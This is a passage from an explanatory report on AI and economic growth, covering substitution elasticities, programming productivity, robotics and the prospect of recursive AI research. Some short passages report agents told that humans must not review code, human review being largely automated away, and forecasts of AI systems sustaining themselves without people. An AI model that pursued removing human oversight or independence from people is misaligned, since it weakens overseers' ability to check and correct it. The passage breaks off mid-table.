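They give two reasons for such a low elasticity. The first is that studies of how easily machines replace workers mostly find values below 1, and a review of those studies found an average of 0.3. The studies include cases where firms handed whole tasks over to machines, so the elasticity between the tasks themselves should be lower still. The second is the history of computers. A chip now holds 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, but the share of business income paid to computers has fallen from about 4.3% in 2000 to 3.0%. Falling prices outweighed rising use, as the formula predicts for an elasticity below 1.

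In their model, growth speeds up a great deal only once AI has removed nearly all the weak links. If machines became infinitely productive at 95% of tasks but could never do the other 5%, output would rise about 3.6-fold at an elasticity of 0.3, and growth would then slow to the rate at which people improve at the remaining tasks. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, adds that weak links delay AI's benefits but may bring its dangers sooner, because someone who uses AI to disable one essential link, such as the financial system, can do enormous damage.

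Jones and Tonetti also simulated future growth. If machines keep improving at the pace typical of American business since 1950, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they did in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and nears 10% by 2040. It then becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. The paper is a preliminary draft and relies on ChatGPT to estimate which tasks firms automated each year, a step Jones and Tonetti call "heroic".

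In these calculations, Jones and Tonetti assume that firms tend to automate the tasks that use the most labour. They defend this with Moravec's paradox, arguing that tasks that are hard for people are easy for machines. If Narayanan is right that the paradox comes from which tasks researchers choose to discuss, that defence weakens. The assumption affects their account of past growth more than the basic logic of weak links, which holds whatever order tasks are automated in.

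Epoch AI's analysis of remote work was far more optimistic. In the pessimistic case, with an elasticity of 0.5 and half the displaced workers moving to other tasks, GDP still doubles. In the formula, unlimited remote work alone multiplies GDP by about 1.5, and the extra physical workers multiply that by about 1.26. In the optimistic case, with an elasticity of 10, GDP grows more than tenfold if the remote workforce grows 100- to 1,000-fold. Barnett thought the optimistic case more likely.

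The main evidence comes from the pandemic. About a third of American workers switched to remote work in 2020, yet GDP fell only about 9% between the last quarter of 2019 and the second quarter of 2020, and much of that fall may have come from people leaving work. Fitting the formula to data from these years gave an elasticity of 12.9, which Barnett advised readers to take "with a huge grain of salt". An accountant working from home is still doing accounts, so the episode mostly shows how easily people could move existing office work home. It is weak evidence on whether more accounting can make up for fewer bricklayers. Barnett accepts that many jobs may already have consisted of tasks people could do remotely, but argues that this would leave even more work for AI to take over.

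The analysis also uses the elasticity of substitution between workers with and without a college education. A review of 682 estimates found that most were between 1 and 3, though the true value may be near 4. The comparison is loose because college graduates and other workers often compete to do the same task, whereas a surgeon's diagnosis cannot replace the operation.

Epoch AI's two arguments rely on very different elasticities of substitution. Erdil and Barnett argue that automating AI research alone would soon stall, citing an elasticity of 0.7 between machines and labour in manufacturing. Barnett argues that automating remote work would transform the economy, and he prefers a value far above 1 for the elasticity between remote and physical work. These arguments could both be right, since the first concerns a different pair of inputs, researchers and computing power. But if the elasticity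 between remote and physical work were 0.7, automating remote work would raise output at most a few-fold, and larger gains would have to wait for robots.

### What happened when AI sped up programming

Software is the first industry in which AI has made one stage of production much cheaper, so it offers a direct test. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one in the same week a year earlier. The table shows output after developers had adopted all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone:

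| Stage | Output compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (versions packaged for users) | 1.3 times |

Code commits rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. This pattern fits an elasticity of substitution of about 0.25 between AI's output and the human work that follows it, such as reviewing changes and deciding what to launch. At that elasticity, making half of a production process free would raise output by only 26%.

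The count of releases may understate the gain, because a release with ten new features counts the same as one with a single bug fix. Sales and downloads would be better evidence, but they are less encouraging. Across four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's, new apps became more common from mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise. Demirer and colleagues cannot tell whether the extra apps were poor or users had not yet found them. Their figures come mainly from public projects and leave out software that companies write for their own use.

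*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracked 802 developers at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told engineers to double the number of pull requests they completed within a year, and the company paid for unlimited use of AI tools. Output rose about 12% when a developer began using AI and kept growing with experience. The company came close to its target in the tenth month. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain.

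The bottleneck moved to code review, in which a colleague checks each change before it goes into the product. Each reviewer's load doubled. Automated review soon covered more changes than human review, and human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. The rate of undone or repaired changes stayed flat, so quality did not visibly suffer, though design faults can take years to surface.

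Other firms also have to choose whether to keep human code review. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) describes one camp that sees it as the obstacle to the gains promised from AI and another that wants people to be accountable at every step. The company StrongDM has taken the first position and instructs its agents that "Code must not be reviewed by humans."

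### Do bottlenecks loosen?

The case described by He and colleagues supports both sides. Human review became the scarce step, as the weak-link account predicts, but the company then automated much of it within months. Economists generally expect inputs to be easier to replace over longer periods, because firms redesign their work around whatever has become cheap. Jones and Tonetti's model allows for part of this. It keeps the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.3, but machines replace labour more easily overall as firms automate new tasks.

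Remote work might also make physical work more productive. Free engineering could produce a house design that needs half as many hours on site, and a doctor who diagnoses by video needs fewer nurses and rooms. The formula treats physical work as a fixed quantity, so it leaves out these gains.

But redesign can be slow. The first commercial power station opened in 1882, and electricity did not overtake steam as American industry's main source of power until 1920, according to Inference Magazine. Even at the company He and colleagues studied, which had chosen to move fast, the gains were large in recently created code but barely present in old code.

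A strict limit would still leave room for very large gains in output. At 2% growth a year, output takes more than 70 years to rise 4.2-fold. If AI achieved that in 20 years, growth would average about 7.4% a year. Even the 1.9-fold limit at an elasticity of 0.5 equals about three decades of 2% growth. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) traces most of the disagreement between economists and AI companies to how much weak links limit output.

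The eventual gain therefore depends most on the elasticity, which nobody has measured well. The estimate from software is about 0.25, Jones and Tonetti use 0.3, Korinek and colleagues use 0.5 while noting that published estimates fall on both sides of 1, and Barnett favours a much higher value. At 0.25, unlimited remote work would raise output by 23%, while above 1 it could raise output without limit. None of these figures comes from observing an economy in which remote work became abundant and physical work did not.

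Over the next few years, how much work AI takes over may matter more than the elasticity. In a paper for Anthropic's research institute, Korinek, Charles Jones and colleagues use the same elasticity in three scenarios and get GDP in 2030 that is 1.6%, 8.3% or 32% higher than without AI. The scenarios differ in how many tasks AI can do, how widely people use it and how much it helps. In the most extreme one, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030. Wages are 11.5% lower in cognitive jobs than they would be without AI and 34% higher in all other jobs, because physical work has become the scarce input. The model does not allow for rapid progress in robotics, which would ease that scarcity.

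If AI makes remote work much cheaper and more abundant, the share of income paid for it, to people and AI companies together, will give early evidence of the elasticity. If that share falls, the elasticity is below 1. If it rises, the elasticity is above 1, and physical work holds back output less than Jones and Tonetti assume.

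## Will remote work or physical work resist automation longer?

Estimates of how far physical work could hold back output assume that AI will take over computer work first, which is likely but not certain. Remote jobs require working independently toward a goal over long periods, which AI can do for some kinds of work but not others. Physical jobs require this too. An electrician who finds that a building's wiring does not match the drawings, for example, has to work out what to do before touching anything. Many physical jobs also require dexterity.

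AI cannot take over a job that needs both judgement and physical skill until it has both. Remote jobs could outlast only physical jobs that take less judgement than they do, such as sorting parcels or driving a taxi around mapped streets. This has already happened to some extent, since Waymo's cars were carrying paying passengers before AI could do an accountant's whole job. For most other physical work, the question is how much longer the lack of capable robot hands would delay automation.

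### Why remote jobs are hard to finish

Most jobs build on earlier work. A new employee spends weeks learning which customer complained last year, why the company does things in an odd order and whom to ask. In Epoch AI's recorded conversation from early 2025, Barnett thought AI's lack of this continuity was probably the main limit on its economic value. He said that after a few hours of conversation, models forgot even its broad outline.

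Programming interviews can rely on short puzzles because people who solve them also tend to do well on long projects, but the two abilities may not go together in a machine. Erdil noted that the best models at competitive programming in early 2025 were not the best at ordinary software engineering. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) makes a similar criticism of GDPval, a test of realistic job tasks that OpenAI built with hundreds of experts. It calls complex benchmarks a fundamentally flawed way to predict when AI will be able to do people's jobs.

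Erdil thought models lacked something besides memory, because they also blundered on very short tasks. His examples came from Colin Fraser, who writes about the limits of language models. In one puzzle, a password is in one of 16 numbered files, opening a file costs $1, and if a file is empty, so are all the files with lower numbers. The password must be in the last file, but even reasoning models opened files at random. In another, a password worth $3 is in one of ten files, and opening each file costs $1. Finding it costs $5.50 on average, so the best move is not to play, but the models usually did.

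Part of the problem was a shortage of training data. The internet has many finished essays and programs but few records of someone making a plan, running into an obstacle and changing course. Erdil thought it more than 80% likely that a trillion tokens of such records could have turned the models of 2025 into competent agents. If office work yields 10 useful tokens a second, the rate that the essay on scaling up robot data assumed for robots, a trillion tokens would take about 28 million hours, or 14,000 people working for a year. At $50,000 each, they would cost about $700 million, which a large AI company could afford.

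Barnett suggested recording people at work and then letting models practise until they succeeded. Erdil agreed that this was the most promising route but did not know how expensive it would be. They soon had a business interest in the answer, because they founded the start-up Mechanize with Besiroglu. Mechanize began by trying to automate software engineering, according to Tech Newsday's *San Francisco Firm Says It Out Loud* (2025).

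### Decades, or 10 to 15 years?

Barnett based his shorter forecast partly on how quickly AI had mastered new abilities: games such as Go in the late 2010s, language in the early 2020s and mathematical reasoning in the mid-2020s. If only three or four abilities were left, he reasoned, AI might be able to do everything in 10 to 15 years. Erdil replied that computing power for AI had grown about a billionfold over that period and would grow only a little over a thousandfold more by 2030. He thought this growth might be enough for one more ability, and guessed that it would not be agency. He also distrusted counting the abilities left, because whenever AI overcomes what looked like the last obstacle, people notice another that they had taken for granted.

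Erdil said he would change his mind if he saw a clear, rapid trend on a test of agency that he could trust, or if models suddenly became good at Pokémon games they had never seen a walkthrough for. Something close to both arrived within two years. METR's time horizons recently doubled about every four months, and GPT-6 Astra solved nearly all of ARC-AGI-3's unfamiliar games. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts that by the end of 2026 AI will have a 50% time horizon of years to decades on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas.

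Barnett was therefore closer than Erdil on the pace of progress. He had also expected models to solve puzzles like Fraser's within a few years, while Erdil thought it would take longer. But Erdil's doubts still apply to work that can't be checked automatically. In April 2026, MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view about how AI capabilities could overtake* reported that AI failed on more than 95% of remote freelance projects, little better than the best agent's 97.5% failure rate in October 2025.

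It is too early to score their forecasts of economic growth, since even Barnett's earliest date is 2035. Revenue is easier to check, and Erdil considered it more informative than mathematics scores. He admitted that in 2023 he had expected leading AI companies to take about ten years to earn $30 billion to $100 billion a year. *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (Axios, 2026) reports a figure in that range after less than three years, though it relies on unnamed sources.

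Erdil's estimate of the time until remote work is automated has also fallen, from 40 years in November 2023 to 30 in the recorded conversation and 20 in his April 2025 essay. Other forecasters have changed direction more than once. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) found that several well-known forecasters, including Kokotajlo and Amodei, moved their dates later during 2025, but everyone it tracked who updated between January and April 2026 moved them earlier.

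### The shrinking speed advantage

Erdil argues that AI's speed advantage over people shrinks as tasks become less artificial, contrary to the common assumption that once AI can do a job, it will do it thousands of times faster. Computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic and about 1,000 times faster at translation. At research tasks like those of Deep Research, an OpenAI agent that searches the web and writes reports, he put the advantage at less than tenfold. Agents have to reason at length before each step, and the tasks they are taking on are increasingly ones that human brains do efficiently.

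Erdil concludes that automating all remote work would at first take at least as much computing power as the brains of the people now doing it. He estimates that a brain performs 10^15 operations a second, which comes to about 8 × 10^24 for the whole human population. At the end of 2024, all of Nvidia's data-centre chips together could perform about 4 × 10^21, as many as four million brains. He calculates that if prices keep falling at the present rate, $10 trillion a year would buy about 10^26 operations a second in 20 years, more than ten times what all human brains provide. This is one of his reasons for expecting remote work to take about two decades to automate.

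The pattern has continued since then, and in robotics AI's speed advantage has disappeared. METR finds that agents are several times faster than people on the computer tasks the agents complete, which is within Erdil's range. GPT-6 Astra took minutes to stand three bottles upright with robot arms, a task that takes a person a few seconds.

But the order in which AI learns tasks doesn't limit how fast it can eventually do them. Better tools alone cut Astra's time on the bottles by about three-quarters. An agent that works at a person's speed can also run overnight, and thousands of copies can work at once if the job divides into independent parts. Chips can speed up remote work almost without limit, but physics soon limits how fast a robot can drive a screw or carry a patient. Even a perfect robot might therefore be only slightly faster than a person at physical work.

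### Millions of bodies

Robots are also short of training data, and recording people helps less because video does not capture touch. Even with enough data, someone would still have to build the robots.

*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates how quickly robot production could grow. Manufacturers built about 16,000 humanoids in 2025, and output has been doubling every six months, though from a tiny base and mostly for research and marketing. The scarcest parts are precision reducers, the gears that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into the slow, strong movement of a joint. Heavily loaded joints, such as the thighs, use planetary reducers. Suppliers make about three million of these a year and a humanoid needs about six, so current supply would allow at most 500,000 humanoids a year, even if no other industry bought the reducers.

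Denain and Rivière then imagined that robots suddenly became useful for most manual work at the end of 2027. New factories take six to nine months to build in China when money is not a constraint, and two years or more in most Western countries, so building them would take up much of 2028. They judged that making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year was clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million plausible. They assumed ordinary human managers and workers, and ignored the possibility that robots would help build more robots.

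If each robot lasted three years, output of ten million a year would sustain 30 million robots. In the United States alone, roughly 100 million jobs cannot be done from home, about 63% of the total on Dingel and Neiman's figures. A robot that worked 16 hours a day, seven days a week, would work 2.8 times as many hours as a person on a 40-hour week. But ZhaoFeng's robots take about 2.5 times as long per part as a person, so at their pace it would replace only about one worker. Replacing most manual workers would therefore take faster or longer-lasting robots, or several more doublings of output.

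Price also matters. Ten million robots a year at $50,000 each would cost $500 billion. Users of the forecasting site Metaculus give a 74% chance that a general-purpose robot able to learn new tasks will cost less than $20,000 by 2030. At that price, the same number of robots would cost less than $200 billion.

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra of METR and Timothy B. Lee of Understanding AI disagree about whether robots are held back mainly by their brains or their bodies. Cotra leans towards brains, as with self-driving cars. Lee points to hands, battery life and repairs. He once visited Starship, whose small wheeled robots deliver lunches along pavements, and concluded that they would soon be everywhere. Six years later the company is far bigger, but its robots are still not everywhere, even though he thinks they needed no major hardware breakthrough. He expects it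 to take 10 to 20 years to get from a humanoid with human abilities to 100 million or more that are cheap and easy to repair.

Lee also thinks companies will often avoid humanoids. A simpler machine bolted to the floor can do 90% of a task if a person sets the box of parts beside it. In that case, machines could do most of the work and still leave people employed for the last few per cent.

### Would better agents speed up robots?

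Progress on agency should help robots, because many of their failures come from poor judgement. Roboticists in the World Economic Forum's *The hardest advances in robotics are behind us* (2026) agreed that robots repeat a process well but struggle to improvise when it breaks down. Carolina Parada, head of robotics at Google DeepMind, said on a panel reported by McKinsey that engineers had to code every step five years earlier, whereas today's models follow spoken instructions and adapt as they go. GPT-6 Astra's skill with robot arms also suggests that general progress carries over to robots, since OpenAI developed it as a general model.

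Teleoperation links remote and physical work even more closely. A person who steers a robot from another city works entirely through a computer, so that is remote work. An AI that could do all remote work could therefore also steer robots wherever a human operator can, provided it reacted quickly enough, which Astra does not yet do. The remaining physical work would be jobs that robots cannot do even with a skilled human operator, such as those that depend on touch, and jobs for which there are too few robots.

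Remote operators already do some physical work from other countries. The news site Rest of World reported in 2025 that robots made by the Tokyo company Telexistence were restocking shelves in more than 300 Japanese convenience stores, while about 60 people in Manila supervised them. Each worker watched around 50 robots and took over with a headset and joysticks when one dropped something, which happened about 4% of the time. The workers earned $250 to $315 a month, so the wages for watching one robot came to about $6 a month per shift. At that price, a robot that needs occasional help can be worth using, and its makers can earn money before they fix the rare failures.

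### People as the hands

AI can also direct people. Cotra asked Lee to imagine workers wearing head cameras and earpieces who do whatever an AI tells them. Lee thought this would be possible a decade or more before robots could do everything people can at a reasonable cost, though he hoped people would refuse. Cotra thought a few thousand people, along with millions of robots, might be enough to keep an AI-run economy going. Lee thought it would take far more people, perhaps tens of millions, because the tasks left for them would be scattered. For example, if a mine in Chile needs a person for 1% of the work, that person has to be in Chile.

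AI guidance already works for at least one skilled physical task. In *Utility of a Deep-Learning Algorithm to Guide Novices to Acquire Echocardiograms* (2021), Narang, Bae and colleagues had eight nurses with no ultrasound experience scan the hearts of 240 patients, following software instructions for moving the probe. Specialists judged the images good enough to assess the size and function of the left ventricle in 98.8% of patients and the size of the right ventricle in 92.5%. The nurses already knew how to handle patients, and the software could immediately detect whether the image was improving. A novice fixing a leaking pipe would get less feedback, and a mistake would do more damage.

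AI's judgement was the weak point in a broader experiment, Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), in which Claude ran a small shop in the company's office for about a month and people restocked the shelves at its request. The shop lost money. Claude sold metal cubes for less than it had paid and did not take up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks worth about $15. A second phase with newer models largely ended the weekly losses. So where people do the manual tasks, better agents alone could reorganise a good deal of physical work. The workers would keep their jobs, but they would need less training and might earn less.

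### An accountant, a nurse and an electrician

The last obstacle differs by occupation, as a rough division of three jobs makes clear:

| Job | Work at a screen | Work in person, little dexterity | Work with skilled hands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accountant | Reconcile accounts, prepare tax returns, check budgets | Attend a stock count, question a client's staff | Almost none |
| Hospital nurse | Keep records, coordinate with doctors, plan discharges | Notice a patient getting worse, explain treatment | Insert a drip, dress a wound, turn a patient in bed |
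| Electrician | Read plans, calculate loads, order parts | Inspect a site, supervise an apprentice | Pull cable through walls, fit boxes, connect wires |

Little of an accountant's work requires a body, so automating it depends almost entirely on agency and judgement. If an agent records an owner's loan to the company as income, the books still balance and nothing crashes, so the error in the tax return is easy to miss. Someone also has to persuade reluctant clients to hand over missing receipts, and a licensed accountant has to sign an audit report and answer for it. Software might therefore do nearly all the bookkeeping while accountants handle doubtful cases and take responsibility for the work.

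*A 36-Hospital Time and Motion Study* (Hendrich, Chow and colleagues, 2008) found that nurses on American hospital wards spent 35% of their practice time on documentation and 21% on coordinating care. Giving medicines, assessing patients and other direct care took up the remaining 44%. If AI did all the paperwork and coordination, nurses could do about 2.3 times as much bedside care. That is an upper limit from an old study, since coordination includes conversations that still need a nurse. Bedside care needs both dexterity and judgement, because a nurse has to find a frail patient's vein and also notice that the patient has become confused since breakfast.

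Electricians would keep most of their work the longest. An AI on a phone could read the plans, suggest a likely fault from a photograph and tell an apprentice what to test next. This might let less experienced workers do more, but somebody still has to feed cable through a wall full of old pipes, and a loose connection can start a fire months later. Wiring new buildings should be easier to automate than repairing old ones, because factories can wire whole wall panels in advance, where conditions are the same every time.

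Erdil distinguishes work done in person from work that needs dexterity, which puts teachers and pharmacists closer to accountants than to electricians. Economists, however, ranked clerical workers, assemblers and machine operators near the bottom when asked how employment in various occupations would change by 2030, according to InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it*. Those jobs include both desk and factory work, but all are routine. Over the next few years, how predictable a job is may matter more than whether someone can do it from home.

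### What forecasts say about the gap

Many forecasts cover only computer work. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for a fully automated programmer from late 2029 to mid-2028. He defines that milestone as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

The experts surveyed in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* are much more cautious, with a median forecast of 2050 for AGI if it arrives this century. The survey's definition of AGI requires AI to outperform nine in ten professionals at most tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Because this definition leaves out physical work, these experts would presumably expect all work to be automated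 even later.

Forecasts for robots mostly concern single abilities. The Metaculus estimate for *When will commercially available robots be able to build a personal computer* is August 2030, about two years after Kokotajlo's date for programmers. Only 19 forecasters contributed, and a computer's parts are rigid and standardised, unlike those in old plumbing.

Cotra gives the shortest estimate of the gap between automating remote and physical work. She expects AI to beat the best human experts at any remote task in the early 2030s, according to *Ajeya Cotra on whether it’s crazy that every AI company’s safety plan is ‘use AI to make AI safe’*. AI could then use human labour to build robots, and within another one or two years AI and robots might be able to make more AI without people. In *Self-sufficient AI* (2026), Cotra considers it plausible that a population of AI systems could survive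 and grow on its own within five to ten years. Lee puts the chance of that within 20 years at below 10%, and his median is 50 years. He expects at least a decade between AI that could run an economy using human physical labour and robots that could affordably replace that labour.

These estimates differ partly because they are for different milestones. Cotra's gap of one or two years ends when there are enough robots to sustain AI, while Lee's decade ends when robots can affordably do everything people do. Denain and Rivière's figures suggest that replacing most manual workers would take longer than Cotra's gap unless robots sped up their own production.

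## Can AI research be automated before other work?

An AI researcher works almost entirely at a screen, so automating the job does not require robots. If agents took over this job while most other work still needed people, they could improve the software they run on, and the improved agents could then make the next improvement sooner. Epoch AI argued in early 2025 that this feedback loop would probably not sustain itself. Since then, AI companies have begun to publish figures on the share of their research that agents do, and economists have tried to estimate whether the loop could sustain itself.

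### How the loop would work

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) set out the case for taking seriously a loop in which AI systems speed up AI research, in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* Their group includes the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic, which are trying to build such systems.

They give several reasons why AI research could be automated first. The work is digital, and much of it has clear measures of success. Automating it would give a company a large lead over its rivals, and AI companies have both the expertise and detailed records of how their own staff do the work. An agent can change a training program, run it briefly and see whether the model learns faster. Narayanan finds this kind of quick feedback missing in law. Researchers can also fail often, because a company can discard ninety-nine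 bad ideas and keep the hundredth, whereas an accountant has to get nearly every tax return right.

The loop then runs as follows:

1. Agents find a way to train or run AI models with less computing.
2. The same chips can now support more agents, or more capable ones.
3. The larger workforce finds the next improvement sooner.

AI could also help design better chips, but a new chip takes years to reach data centres. A company can give its agents a better algorithm the day it finds one, so the debate centres on software.

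*AI 2027* tells this as a story about a fictional company. In March 2027 the company runs 200,000 copies of an AI that programs better than any person, yet its algorithms improve only about four times as fast as they would with people alone, because programming is not the only thing that limits progress. By September a better model has raised the speedup to about fifty times. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson make the argument more formally in a 2025 report for the research organisation Forethought. Both are also among Chan's co-authors.

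Chan and colleagues estimate the size of the workforce from how much text a company's computers can produce. OpenAI can generate about 10^13 tokens a day, and a model working on a research task that would take a person a day produces roughly 500,000. The same computers could therefore do the work of

10^13 ÷ 500,000 = 20 million researchers.

The true figure could be ten times higher or lower, but even two million would be far more than the thousands of people the leading companies employ. The estimate assumes that an AI with expert ability would cost no more to run than today's models. Erdil expects it to cost more, because agents need more computing power as their tasks become more realistic.

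### Would progress speed up or fade?

A workforce of millions will not speed up progress if good ideas become harder to find faster than the workforce grows. Chan and colleagues describe the balance with an equation for software quality, A:

growth rate of A = c × A^(λ − β)

Here λ measures how much additional researchers contribute, β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find, and c is a constant. The equation assumes that AI does all the research, so doubling A doubles the number of researchers. Progress accelerates if λ is larger than β and slows if it is smaller. Researchers usually quote the ratio r = λ/β, so the dividing line is r = 1.

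Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated r from the history of three areas of AI research and got central values between 1.2 and 1.9. On average λ was 1.40 and β was 1.01, so each doubling of software quality would take about 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, as recent ones have, the second would take 3.4 and the third 2.6. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress would be more than ten times as fast as today.

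The calculation is sensitive to r. With r = 1.2 and the same β, a tenfold acceleration would take about 31 months and require software to become more than 80,000 times better, compared with about 360 times under the average estimates. Nobody knows whether software can still improve that much. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that better algorithms cut the computing needed to train a model to the level of OpenAI's GPT-2 about 700-fold from 2019 to 2026.

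For two of the three areas, the range of plausible values also extends below 1, where the loop fades. The estimates may be too high because research staff and computing power grew together in those years, so some of the gains attributed to researchers may have come from bigger computers. They may also be too low because they leave out improvements that companies make after a model's main training run. The equation certainly fails in the long run, since the average estimates give infinitely many doublings within about 19 months.

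### What carries over from the medical laboratory?

Epoch AI's first objection was that research takes more than abstract reasoning, which it judged enough for only six of a medical scientist's fourteen tasks. The table shows seven of the fourteen, including the five most important, with a rough equivalent from AI research added on the right:

| Medical scientist's task | Importance out of 100 | Is abstract reasoning enough? | Rough equivalent in AI research |
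|---|---|---|---|
| Follow safety procedures with toxic materials | 92 | No | None |
| Evaluate the effects of drugs and microorganisms | 91 | No | Measure how a change affects a model |
| Plan and direct studies of disease | 87 | No | Plan and direct experiments |
| Prepare and analyse tissue samples | 87 | No | Prepare and check training data |
| Standardise drug doses and procedures | 82 | Yes | Standardise training settings |
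| Write articles for journals | 75 | Yes | Write articles |
| Use equipment such as electron microscopes | 70 | No | Run jobs on a computing cluster |

Much of what keeps a reasoning model from doing a medical scientist's job is physical work that AI research does not involve. AI researchers work with data files instead of samples and a computing cluster instead of a microscope, and an agent can operate the cluster by typing. But planning and directing studies requires agency and judgement over a long project in both fields. The objection therefore applies only partly to AI research, and how much it matters depends on how quickly agents improve.

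OpenAI sorted the output of its researchers' coding agents into phases of research, from deciding what to work on to communicating results. In January 2026 most of the output was code. OpenAI reported that by August agents were doing much more of everything, especially technical help and monitoring training runs, but high-level planning was still a tiny share of their output. The records don't show whether agents are bad at planning or researchers prefer to do it themselves.

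Epoch AI also concluded that by the time AI could do a researcher's whole job, it would already have automated a broad range of routine jobs. That would follow if research required every skill those jobs require, but AI researchers don't have to calm angry customers, stock shelves or sign audit reports. AI could therefore become good enough for research before it is good enough for reception work, and companies that pay researchers very high salaries have a strong reason to automate research first.

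How much the remaining human tasks slow the loop depends on whether better software makes AI more efficient or more capable. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes efficiency, which lets the same chips run more copies of an AI, from capability, which shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. Suppose the elasticity of substitution between research tasks is 0.5, AI labour is unlimited and AI can do half the tasks. If the human researchers all moved to the other half, research output would rise fourfold, and extra copies of the same AI would add nothing. An AI that left people only a quarter of the tasks would raise the limit to sixteenfold. On this reasoning, a model that learns to choose good research questions would matter more than millions of extra copies of one that writes code.

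### Experiments also need compute

Epoch AI based its second objection on the computing that experiments use, which the *Efficiency vs Capability* calculation leaves out. Even a good idea for training models has to be tested by training one. Among the software fields Epoch AI compared, AI has had both the fastest growth in computing for experiments and the fastest software progress, each about three- to fourfold a year. This is weak evidence that progress depends on experiments, since the match could be a coincidence.

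If ideas and experiments can't easily replace each other, adding many AI researchers would soon leave them short of computers. Using an elasticity of 0.7 borrowed from manufacturing, Epoch AI expected the loop of AI speeding up AI research to die out after less than a tenfold improvement in efficiency. By one estimate, researchers' pay makes up about a third of the cost of developing a large model. With that share and elasticity, the standard formula implies that ten times as many researchers with the same computing power would speed up research about 1.7 times, and unlimited researchers about 2.6 times. But the manufacturing figure, which describes workers and machines, may be a poor guide to ideas and experiments.

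*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) tries to estimate the elasticity for AI research. It uses data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, when computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If companies responded by buying far more computing per researcher, computing and researchers are easy to substitute for each other.

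They did the calculation in two ways and got opposite answers. When they measured raw computing power, they found an elasticity of 2.58, which would leave room for an explosion. When they measured how many experiments close to the size of the company's largest models the computing power could run, they found −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the figure is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

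The two answers conflict because the computing needed for the largest models grew faster than its price fell. Suppose computing becomes 10 times cheaper while the largest models need 100 times as much of it. Each full-sized experiment then costs 10 times as much. If a company now spends more on computing, it is taking advantage of a low price under the first method, but paying a high price for something it cannot do without under the second.

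The data are too weak to settle the matter. There are 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company always used a third as much computing for research as for training. A later estimate is that OpenAI used nine times as much for experiments as for final training runs in 2024. The two figures may rest on different definitions of training, and a constant error would have little effect on the results. But if the true ratio changed over the years, both elasticities could be wrong. Whitfill and Wu warn that the second could be badly wrong, because their assumption holds the number of experiments fixed.

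Which method is better depends on whether small experiments predict results in large models. If they do, a million AI researchers could test ideas with little computing power. Researchers already extrapolate from very small runs, and AI might do it better. Erdil doubts that this is enough, because most important software innovations seem to work only at large scale. As evidence for his view, Cunningham and colleagues cite a finding that algorithms have improved about 2.5-fold a year at the scale of the leading models but only 1.5-fold at small scale. In an extreme version of this pattern, better algorithms would stop helping until somebody built a bigger computer.

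OpenAI's researchers seem to have more experiments worth running than chips to run them on. In August 2026, the company restricted the conditions under which they could run GPT-6 Astra, and the number of chips assigned to training experiments with that class of model fell by 59% in a week. Work on other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity. The episode does not show how much faster the researchers would work with more chips.

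Training time can limit AI research even with plenty of chips, since a leading model can take three months or more to train. A company can shorten the wait by improving an existing model instead of starting from scratch, but nobody knows how far one can be improved.

In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues still considered the evidence on the elasticity inconclusive. They suggested that companies give research teams randomly chosen amounts of extra labour and computing and compare the teams' progress. A cheaper option would be to ask research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the staff, twice the computing, or both.

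Erdil's estimate of a roughly 10% chance of a software-only explosion by 2035 reflects this uncertainty. He also wrote that the chance would be about 50% if his arguments against such an explosion failed. Together, these estimates imply that he gives the arguments about a 20% chance of failing, so he is fairly confident in them even though he described them as weak.

Other forecasts vary widely, partly because they concern different events. In August 2025 experts gave a median 20% chance, and superforecasters 8%, that growth in effective computing (chips and algorithms combined) would triple by 2029. In May 2026 Anthropic's Jack Clark gave a 60% chance that an AI able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, describes a July 2025 workshop whose participants disagreed about whether a sharp acceleration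 was likely. Some saw AI research tools as an ordinary extension of existing software.

### What AI companies report about their own research

The most direct evidence comes from inside the companies, so outsiders mostly cannot check it:

| Measure | Result | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|
| Share of Anthropic's AI research and development that Claude leads | About 1% in March 2026, 26% in August | Anthropic, using its own models as raters |
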